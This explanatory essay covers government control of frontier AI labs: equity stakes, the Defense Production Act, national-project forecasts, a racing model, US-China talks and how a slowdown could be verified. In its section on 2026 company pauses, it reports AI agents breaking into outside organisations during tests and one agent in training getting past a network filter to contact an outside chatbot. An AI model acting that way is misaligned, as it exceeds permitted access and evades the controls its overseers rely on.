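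Deployment practices seem more likely to spread. If the Pentagon gets a promise that no supplier can switch off the models it uses, a bank or a power company may ask for the same promise for a similar reason. Each request would be reasonable, but together they would make it harder to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic could switch off two models for every customer because it ran them itself. It could not have done that with copies installed on customers' own networks.

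Good practices can also spread from military to civilian AI. The Pentagon's rule that AI-written code counts as unverified would suit most companies, and White House policy now makes research on reliable and controllable AI a priority for national security agencies. Civilian developers could use any results the agencies publish, but the public will get little of the benefit if the work stays classified, even though the same companies build both military and civilian models.

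## State ownership, from equity stakes to a single national project

A government that dislikes the limits a supplier imposes could try to own the supplier. The US government already holds shares in dozens of companies, and in 2026 President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all favoured giving the public a share of the leading AI companies. Some people expect the government to go much further and run frontier AI itself.

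### Six forms of ownership and control

| Form | What the state gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | Shares, but no say in decisions | The stake of about 10% in Intel |
| Stake with votes | Votes, a board seat or a veto over some decisions | The Pentagon's 2026 deal with Elmet, which makes tungsten materials |
| Soft nationalization | Growing control over private companies through law, contracts and pressure | The limits on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 |
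| Compelled contracts | The power to make a company accept an order | General Motors' ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic |
| Full nationalization | The whole company or its assets | Britain's coal mines in 1947 |
| Single national project | One state-directed programme that absorbs or replaces the private laboratories | The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs |

The order is approximate, because a government's control over a company doesn't always match the size of its stake. When the Trump administration approved Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel, it took a golden share, which has no monetary value according to Cato Institute's *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*. Yet when US Steel planned to stop production at its Granite City plant but keep paying the workers, the administration made it continue processing steel there. By contrast, the government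 is Intel's largest shareholder but has no board seat.

A government can also control a company without using shares. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 during a scandal, and that the board brought him back 11 days later after Trump lobbied it directly.

The terms of a stake therefore matter more than its size. The Pentagon committed $450 million to Elmet and got the right to appoint a director, block a change of control and reserve all the output of the projects it funds. If a frontier lab accepted similar terms, the Pentagon could claim all the computing power it helped pay for.

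### OpenAI's 5% and Sanders's 50%

According to *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026), Altman first pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025. By July 2026 OpenAI was suggesting that each leading American AI company give 5% of its shares to a public fund, modelled on the one that invests Alaska's oil wealth. OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*).

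The financial benefit to the public would be small. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, OpenAI's contribution would give each American about $6 a year. OpenAI might gain more. In Patterson and Mallaby's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Mallaby says he suspects that Altman wants investors to believe the government will send OpenAI business, which would help it sell shares to the public.

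Trump liked the idea. On 5 June he told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He hoped that people would like AI better if they benefited from it.

Sanders wants a share large enough to change what the companies do. According to its summary, his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time tax of 50%, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue. Seven commissioners would vote the shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, at most four could belong to one party, and one would have to be an expert on AI safety. With half the votes, they could block almost any shareholder decision, and they could win most votes with support from a few other shareholders.

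Sanders's office estimates the fund at $7 trillion. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or slightly over $1,000 per American. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would have been worth less than $1 trillion together, so most of the fund would consist of shares in other companies, such as chipmakers and data centre owners. It's unclear where the cash for the payout would come from. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, and a fund that sold shares to pay dividends would gradually give up its votes.

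*An End to AI Competition?*, from the free-market think tank American Action Forum, explains how the tax would work. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones and give them to the government, leaving existing owners with half the company. The government's directors would have to pursue goals such as public safety even when that hurts the company, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

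The immunity from lawsuits matters most for safety. It would let a director vote to delay a dangerous model without fear of being sued by shareholders, but it would also protect a director who delayed a model to please a president. American Action Forum also worries that government directors with the same instructions at every company would stop the companies from competing, even though the bill forbids them to coordinate.

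David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, objected that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in mass surveillance. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* raises the possibility of bailouts, since a government that owns shares has a reason to rescue the company with public money. Sanders's bill bars the fund from paying for a bailout, but a later Congress could pay for one from the ordinary budget.

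None of these proposals had produced a public stake in a frontier laboratory by the end of November. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* points out that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The Democrats won both chambers that month, but their 56 Senate seats are fewer than the 60 normally needed to pass a contested bill and the 67 needed to override a veto. Sanders's bill is therefore very unlikely to pass before the next presidential election. A small voluntary stake is more likely, because Trump has already spoken in favour of one.

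The number of government stakes in other companies has grown quickly. Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 companies in which the administration has taken or announced a stake, though 22 of the deals had only been announced. The Senate's draft defence bill would let the Pentagon buy stakes until 2037 in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, a list that doesn't include AI laboratories. The existing deals have a weaker legal basis than the bill would provide. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes*, argues that the Pentagon's likely legal justifications for them don't hold up.

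The next administration will inherit the shares. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives are already considering how to use them for their own goals after the 2028 election. A company that gives the government a stake because it trusts Trump may later have a shareholder it trusts much less.

### When the regulator owns shares

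A government that owns part of a laboratory loses money when it holds back one of the laboratory's models. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the US government would lose about $4.3 billion on paper with a 5% stake, over 400 times the annual budget of CAISI, its testing centre. With a 50% stake, it would lose $42.6 billion.

Officials wouldn't lose this money themselves, so they would feel the pressure less than a private owner would. But a president who had promised every household a dividend would not want to explain why it had shrunk. Some officials may also have their own money at stake. Trump's September disclosure shows he bought or sold shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, according to Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026).

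Another danger is that the government favours a company it partly owns over that company's rivals. After the government bought a stake in Intel, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly called the heads of other technology companies and asked them to consider Intel as a supplier. Lutnick also signed the order that took Fable 5 off the market. If his department had owned part of OpenAI at the time, nobody could have been sure that the order was about security.

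Altman's plan would reduce this problem by giving the government the same percentage of each leading company. The government would then have less reason to favour one of them, but more reason to protect all of them from new competitors and costly safety rules.

Ownership could also help the government regulate, because a representative who attends board meetings might learn about a dangerous model while it is still in internal use. The current rules on releases don't ensure this. However, Congress could require laboratories to report such models without the government buying any shares. A stake is therefore hard to justify on safety grounds unless it comes with powers that the government can't get through legislation. If the aim is to share the profits, a tax would do that too.

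If the government took shares anyway, it could limit the conflict of interest by giving them to a separate fund with no voting rights and no contact with the officials who decide on releases. This would work only if the president couldn't replace the fund's managers and those officials at will.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private companies for the sake of national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes several powers:

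- The government can put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. Agencies do this regularly, including for software.
- It can make a capable company accept a contract.
- It can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions it chooses. It rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War but has rarely used the power since.
- It can demand information. President Biden used this power to make AI developers report on training and safety tests.

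Another part of the act allows financial incentives. Trump used it for oil production on 22 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. The act was due to expire that September, so the administration evidently considers it still in force.

Lawyers disagree about whether the government can demand a product that the company doesn't make. Suppose the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without its contractual limits. The government could argue that the model is the same and only the terms of sale have changed. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't sell Claude without those limits to anyone, so the government is asking for a new product. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.

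An order to retrain Claude so that it refuses less would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and courts tend to be sceptical when an agency claims sweeping powers from unclear wording. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if judges treat a developer's training choices as speech. This is the most important limit on the act for a military that wants "minimal refusal rates", and no court has tested it.

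Threatening to use the Defense Production Act can work even if the legal basis is doubtful. Lawfare reported that Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February, then apparently dropped the idea in favour of the supply chain designation. In November, Pentagon leaders reportedly discussed using the act as leverage to get Nvidia to take Huang back. The Washington Post attributed this to three unnamed people, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, but a Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place. The act gives the government no clear power to choose a chief executive, but one of the three people said the government could have forced Nvidia to make more for the military, which would have cut into its profits.

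The act doesn't let the president take over a company. It once allowed him to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without permission from Congress. Nationalizing a laboratory would therefore almost certainly need a new law, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners. OpenAI and Anthropic alone would have cost about $1.75 trillion at their 2026 valuations.

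### Will the US create a national project?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a national project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In a chapter called "The Project", he predicted that the US government would be running some kind of programme to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. His argument has three main premises:

1. AI far beyond human ability would decide which country is militarily dominant.
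2. No startup can protect such a system from foreign spies or be trusted to command it.
3. Officials will understand this once the systems become powerful enough, and will act as they do in a war.

He did not insist on formal nationalization. He thought the government might work with the laboratories as it does with Lockheed Martin, through contracts or a joint venture. But he expected a few hundred leading researchers to eventually work together at a secure site.

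In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, with long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. The commission assumed that the US was racing China to AGI, although Chinese policy seems to aim mainly at wide use of AI.

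In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke instead predicted that the government would combine laws, contracts, security rules and oversight, taking only as much control as national security seemed to require. Their main premise was that officials could get what they needed this way without the cost, legal trouble and lost innovation of a takeover.

The economist Alex Tabarrok compares AI with electricity and engines. Armies depend on both, but so does nearly everyone else, and the US government mostly regulated and bought them instead of taking them over. The comparison is weaker outside the US, since Britain and France nationalized most of their electricity supply in the 1940s. The comparison also doesn't rule out a separate military programme, because an air force can commission its own jet engines while private companies make engines for cars.

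Cheng and Katzke's forecast of "soft nationalization" has fitted events best so far. In 2026 the US government restricted one laboratory's models by letter, asked another to delay a launch, punished a supplier for its contract terms and collected voluntary promises from six companies, without taking over any laboratory. But the term is broad enough to cover almost any pressure short of a takeover. Their prediction that officials would take only the control they needed has fitted events less well, since a judge found that the Pentagon had exceeded its legal powers against Anthropic.

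Aschenbrenner was right that officials would get much more involved as models became more capable. Eight companies agreed to work on classified military networks, and the Pentagon's contract lets OpenAI engineers work inside military headquarters, which somewhat resembles the Lockheed Martin version of his forecast. But the laboratories still compete, choose what to train and sell mainly to the public. His deadline hasn't passed, so it's too early to call the forecast wrong. A merger of research teams, or an order giving one programme most of the country's advanced chips, would be strong evidence for it.

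The commission's recommendation has had less effect. Congress has not created an AGI programme, and the Genesis Mission is a science programme. The new Super Intelligence Force isn't a national project either. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, which makes it a powerful committee. But Trump's announcement, reprinted in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), doesn't give it a laboratory or computing power.

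Tabarrok's comparison also fits the evidence, because commercial customers still pay for most of the industry's growth. A serious attack or a sudden Chinese lead could change that quickly. Governments have often taken control of private industry in emergencies, and there has been no emergency on that scale in the past two years.

### How well does the Manhattan Project fit?

In 1942, the US government could gather the knowledge needed for an atomic bomb more easily than it could gather the knowledge needed for frontier AI today. University physicists had worked out most of the theory, and no company knew how to build a bomb, so the army could recruit the experts and develop the practical knowledge inside its own programme. The equivalent knowledge about frontier AI is already held by companies, in their code and by their staff, and Chinese laboratories have much of it. A national project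 would have to take over existing companies or persuade their staff to leave.

The Manhattan Project also differed in its funding. Taxpayers paid its cost of about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion to $40 billion in today's money, whereas private investors put at least seven times as much into American AI companies in 2025 alone. The government could afford to match them if Congress treated AI as an emergency, but the companies don't need it to. In October 2026 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pledged over $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, so some money now goes from the companies to the government.

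In staffing, a national AI project could resemble the Manhattan Project more closely than many people assume. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, mostly to build and run factories. Many of them worked for contractors such as DuPont, which operated plants the government owned. A modern project could hire AI laboratories in the same way, and it would need far fewer scientists. But wartime physicists joined to defeat Nazi Germany, while AI researchers in peacetime can take well-paid jobs elsewhere. Security rules would exclude other researchers. Lutnick's June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models for two weeks.

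The biggest difference between frontier AI and the atomic bomb is that AI has a civilian market. The bomb had no commercial buyers, so the government gave up no sales by keeping it secret. Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of about $47 billion in May 2026. A national AI project would have to either stop selling its best models and replace that income with taxes, or run a huge commercial business alongside a secret military program.

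The Manhattan Project bought up scarce uranium, and a president could similarly use the Defense Production Act to send advanced chips to one AI programme first. That would slow other American developers without the government having to buy them. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. The Manhattan Project analogy is most useful for thinking about chips and contractors but most misleading about money and customers.

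### Alternatives to a national project

In a 2025 paper on four institutions for governing frontier AI, Haydn Belfield proposes a public-private partnership between the US and its allies to carry out the largest training runs. He concludes that this partnership could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than a project led by big technology companies or a single state. His main premise is that the US and its allies control the supply of advanced chips, so they can decide who trains frontier models.

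That premise is fairly strong, but the allies would also have to trust Washington. The June order against Anthropic cut off British and Japanese users along with Chinese ones. A partnership would need a treaty that prevents the US from cutting off its partners, or at least gives them some of the chips and a copy of the model weights. Each extra copy would give thieves another target.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a case for private ownership in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Bostrom concludes that this model deserves serious consideration, particularly if AGI arrives soon. His main reason is that it relies on familiar company law and property rights, so countries could adopt it faster than they could create a new international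 body. If other countries share in the gains, they also have less reason to fear or sabotage the leading company.

OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares on the stock market, which would be a step in this direction. But small shareholders have little control over a company, and the government where it operates can override all of its shareholders. A foreign investor with 2% of Anthropic would still have lost access to Fable 5 in June. US limits on investment in Chinese AI also make it harder for the two countries to own much of each other's companies. Open investment would therefore share profits more reliably than it would share control.

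Forethought tentatively prefers several Western projects, which would concentrate power less than a single one, provided that the government regulates them. The events of 2026 suggest that such regulation is hard to achieve. The US had several laboratories but no settled rules for releases, and officials often dealt with the laboratories through private letters and calls. A state that can deal with each company separately in this way already has some of an owner's influence, with fewer of the duties. Published rules and access to courts would preserve more of the independence that makes several laboratories safer than one.

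## Would states race harder than companies, or slow down?

A government that can influence every frontier laboratory in its country could slow them all down or speed them up. People who expect a slowdown usually base their view on the government's legal powers, while those who expect it to speed them up base theirs on what its leaders fear.

### Why states might slow AI down

The argument has four steps:

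1. A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff to rivals that carry on, so it won't pause for long.
2. A government can make every laboratory on its territory pause at once, so none of them loses ground to a domestic rival.
3. Governments can sign treaties that cover foreign laboratories and let inspectors check them. Companies can't, and competitors who agree to hold back products may break competition law.
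4. Leaders will want to use these powers once they see how dangerous the technology is, because a disaster would hurt their own country too.

There is good evidence that governments have the power to slow AI development. The US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market with one letter, and Beijing could probably close a laboratory with an order. It is doubtful whether they would use that power to slow down. A leader who worries more about a rival country than about the AI will use it for other purposes.

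### Why states might speed AI up

The opposing argument also has four steps:

1. Leaders believe that the country with the most powerful AI will dominate the others militarily.
2. When a company loses a race, its owners lose money. A country could lose a war or its independence, so its leaders will accept a bigger risk of an accident to avoid losing.
3. A government can put more into the race than a company can, by raising taxes and by sending scarce chips and electricity to one programme.
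4. The rival government reasons the same way, so each side's effort frightens the other into doing more.

President Trump seems to hold the belief in the first step. In November 2026 he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US "must stay ahead". Beijing may be less convinced, since its policy seems to aim mainly at wide use of AI, but it would probably respond to an American crash programme.

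Leaders who fear defeat can still show restraint. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the leaders of all three. But the treaty allowed underground tests, and the arsenals kept growing.

Companies also race hard. Investors have put enormous sums into the American ones, and a founder who thinks AI will remake the world may want to be first for reasons that have little to do with sales. The difference between how hard companies race and how hard states would is probably smaller than the argument implies.

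### A model of a race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model that can represent both arguments. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

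A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much each team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader's safety is then Δ/e, capped at 1. The result follows from the other team's choice:

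1. The leader picks a safety level s. To overtake it, the follower must make up a deficit of Δ, so it has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ.
2. If the follower overtakes, its AI succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ. Its expected payoff is the same number, because success is worth 1 and disaster is worth 0.
3. If the follower stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower gets 1 − e. Its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
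4. Overtaking is better for the follower only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s greater than Δ/e.

The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. Setting it any lower would only raise the leader's own chance of disaster.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The follower could win by cutting its safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. Staying behind gives it the same payoff, 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3, so it gains nothing by cutting safety. If enmity doubles to 0.8 and the teams' skills stay the same, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

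### What a state can change

A government that takes over or backs a laboratory can change the lead, the enmity or both.

| | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The state raises only enmity | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| The state raises only the lead | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| The state doubles both | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

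State involvement makes the leader safer only if it increases the lead proportionally more than it increases enmity. It's hard to increase one without the other. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new limits cover Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries' data centres, and Beijing called them "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report. If the limits work, they increase the American lead, but they also give Chinese leaders another reason to mind losing.

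The effect of merging a country's laboratories also depends on who the closest rival is. Suppose an American laboratory is 0.05 ahead of another American one and 0.2 ahead of the best Chinese one, with enmity of 0.4 between all of them. Its safety is 0.05/0.4, or about 0.13. If the government merges the two American laboratories and enmity towards China doubles, safety rises to 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. But if the Chinese laboratory was also only 0.05 behind, the merger doesn't lengthen the lead, and safety falls to 0.05/0.8, or about 0.06.

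Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when the teams' capabilities are random. With capabilities between 0 and 0.5 and enmity of 0.8, their formulas give a 79% chance of disaster for two teams and 90% for five, if every team knows all the teams' capabilities. If two teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, the chance is 69%. Better spying could make a race more dangerous, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

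These percentages aren't forecasts. They come from the assumption that cutting corners matters more than skill, and the risk falls as skill matters more.

### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simplified, since real teams have only a rough idea of each other's capabilities, dislike some rivals more than others, and adjust their behaviour as the race goes on.

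The model assumes that the teams agree on how dangerous the AI is, which is a more serious limitation when comparing states with companies. A president who thinks a disaster is unlikely whatever he does will see no harm in cutting precautions, and will cut them even with a large lead. A laboratory's staff might judge the danger better because they see the worrying test results first, but owning shares in the company could make their judgement worse.

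A leader in the model also always spends its lead on safety. A government might spend it on getting further ahead.

A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that AI systems may need to be safe in some respects to work well in the real world. Customers want AI agents that follow instructions, so some safety work pays for itself. Customer demand would pay for much less of the work on rare, catastrophic failures, which most customers never see.

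The same reader proposes adding a government regulator, which changes the result. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and a regulator stops both teams from going below a safety level of 0.9. The follower can then gain at most 0.1 by cutting corners, which isn't enough to catch up, so the leader can choose full safety at any level of enmity. This is the best version of the argument that states slow AI down. However, the rule has to bind both teams, and no regulator has power over both an American team and a Chinese one.

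### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped the promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles how the leader behaves in the racing model, where its caution depends on how far ahead it is.

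Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down later that year, each time after something had gone wrong:

- In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).
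- Anthropic found that its own models had breached outside organisations during tests. It paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).
- On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools.

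OpenAI paused while its competitors were free to continue, so the claim that a company can't pause unless its competitors do is too strong. But the pauses of known length lasted weeks, and the companies themselves decided what to stop and when to restart.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a 12 September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Admitting evaluators was the only proposal that companies could act on at once without a competitor's consent, which supports the view that a longer slowdown needs a government.

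### How the two governments responded

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports Trump saying that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. His administration answered the calls for pacing mainly with the voluntary White House accord. He sounded more open to regulation after meeting Xi in November, when he told Fox News that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reports.

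Some members of Congress want to go much further. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, but China's main governance framework still makes development the first priority. Neither government is publicly known to have ordered a laboratory to stop training a model. The US government delayed releases in June, which limits who can use a model but lets the laboratory keep building the next one. On the public record, companies did more than governments in 2026 to slow training itself. That counts against the idea that leaders will slow AI down once they hear the warnings, though a worse accident might change their minds.

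### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* cites this agreement as a precedent for what Trump and Xi discussed two years later. The 2024 statement is narrow and has no inspectors, and both sides gave up little by making it, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war.

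The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI under Trump in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, when Xi visited Washington, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

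An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American laboratory's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick call could help, if Chinese officials believed it. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and "who sits at each end". The published texts answer neither question.

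Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Such an agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. The Chinese account says only that the countries should coordinate to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026).

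Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Nobody has said which actions count as major, or whether approving a whole operation is enough when software then picks the individual targets. The understanding is therefore best seen as a shared position, and either army could probably keep its current plans and claim to comply. Congress could make the US commitment firmer. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills on human responsibility and judgement in military AI, but neither has passed.

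It's unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th, but by early December there was no public report that it had happened or been cancelled. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to swap best practices for testing advanced models before release.

The talks may lower enmity a little, but they don't yet bind either side, and none of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Bessent separated the military understanding from the race, which he said the US must win, and said better American models were the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese ones (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military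 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Governments might slow each other down without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer.

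They reason that no major power would let a rival gain AI strong enough to dominate it. If one tried to build it, the others could sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Because each government knows this, none makes an all-out attempt. This standoff needs little trust, and large data centres are hard to hide or protect.

The main objection is that the threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing and reliably stop it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, explain that security would have to be strong enough to keep the models from terrorists but weak enough for a rival state to monitor and sabotage the project. They think projects are probably easy to monitor and sabotage today because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. If a breakthrough let a small, hidden site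 do the same work, a government might learn of the project too late to stop it.

Nuclear deterrence is simpler because a government that retaliates for a nuclear attack knows that the attack has happened. A government that sabotages an AI project has to act before the project succeeds, on the basis of an estimate. If it waits until it is certain, it may be too late, but if it acts early, it may hit an ordinary commercial data centre. The country it attacked could retaliate, and the two would then be at war over a model that might never have worked.

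Hendrycks and his co-authors would reply that powerful states will consider sabotage anyway, so it's better to agree in advance on what would provoke it. That's a good reason to talk about red lines, but it doesn't make the standoff stable.

### Four scenarios

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless the world changes course. They compare four ways in which governments could respond:

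- In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development, then use them. Work resumes only when researchers can justify confidence that it's safe, possibly after decades.
- In "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and use it to control AI development everywhere.
- In "Light-Touch", private companies carry on with little regulation.
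- In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold each other back as Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

They rate the danger of each:

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

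"Bad lock-in" means harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship. In their view, replacing lightly regulated companies with a national project would reduce misuse because fewer people could get the models, but it would increase the danger of war and dictatorship. It wouldn't reduce the risk of losing control of AI, since the government would be racing too.

The ratings are the two researchers' judgements, and they depend heavily on the belief that nobody yet knows how to control AI much smarter than people. Someone who thinks this problem is likely to be solved along the way would lower the "high" ratings for loss of control and worry more about the benefits a halt would delay. But even someone less pessimistic could accept Barnett and Scher's more modest point that governments could build the off switch without deciding in advance to use it, and that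 the same monitoring would help against terrorists.

They also doubt that Light-Touch can last, because they expect governments to get more involved as AI becomes important to armies and economies. The events of 2026 fit that prediction, but the involvement so far has mostly been ad hoc and hasn't moved the US clearly towards either a halt or a national project.

### What a slowdown would have to verify

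If Washington and Beijing agreed to slow down, each would want proof that the other was complying. Chips are the obvious thing to count, since few factories can make the best ones. A monitoring system would need at least:

- A limit that both sides define in the same way, such as a maximum amount of computing power for one training run.
- A register of advanced chips, with checks that they are where their owners say they are.
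- A way to tell what a known data centre is doing, for example from power records and tamper-resistant logs, without giving inspectors the model weights.
- A way to find secret data centres, through satellite images, electricity use and whistleblowers.
- An agreed response to violations, so that a suspicious reading doesn't lead straight to sabotage.

By a rough calculation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, one of the thresholds in China's draft export controls, would keep about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips busy for 100 days and draw roughly 40 megawatts. This assumes each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run that large would be hard to hide from a determined intelligence service. But if better methods halved the required computing power every year, about 3,600 chips would be enough after three years. The limit would then have to fall over time, and inspectors would have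 to track smaller and smaller sites.

Counting chips also misses progress that doesn't come from a large training run, such as gains from running an existing model for longer on each problem. A country could steal a finished model, so a slowdown would also need better protection for model weights.

Inspections could even make things worse if they revealed how close the race was. In the racing model, teams that know each other's capabilities usually take more risks than teams that know nothing. Inspectors could reduce this problem by reporting only whether each country had kept to the limit, not how good its models were.

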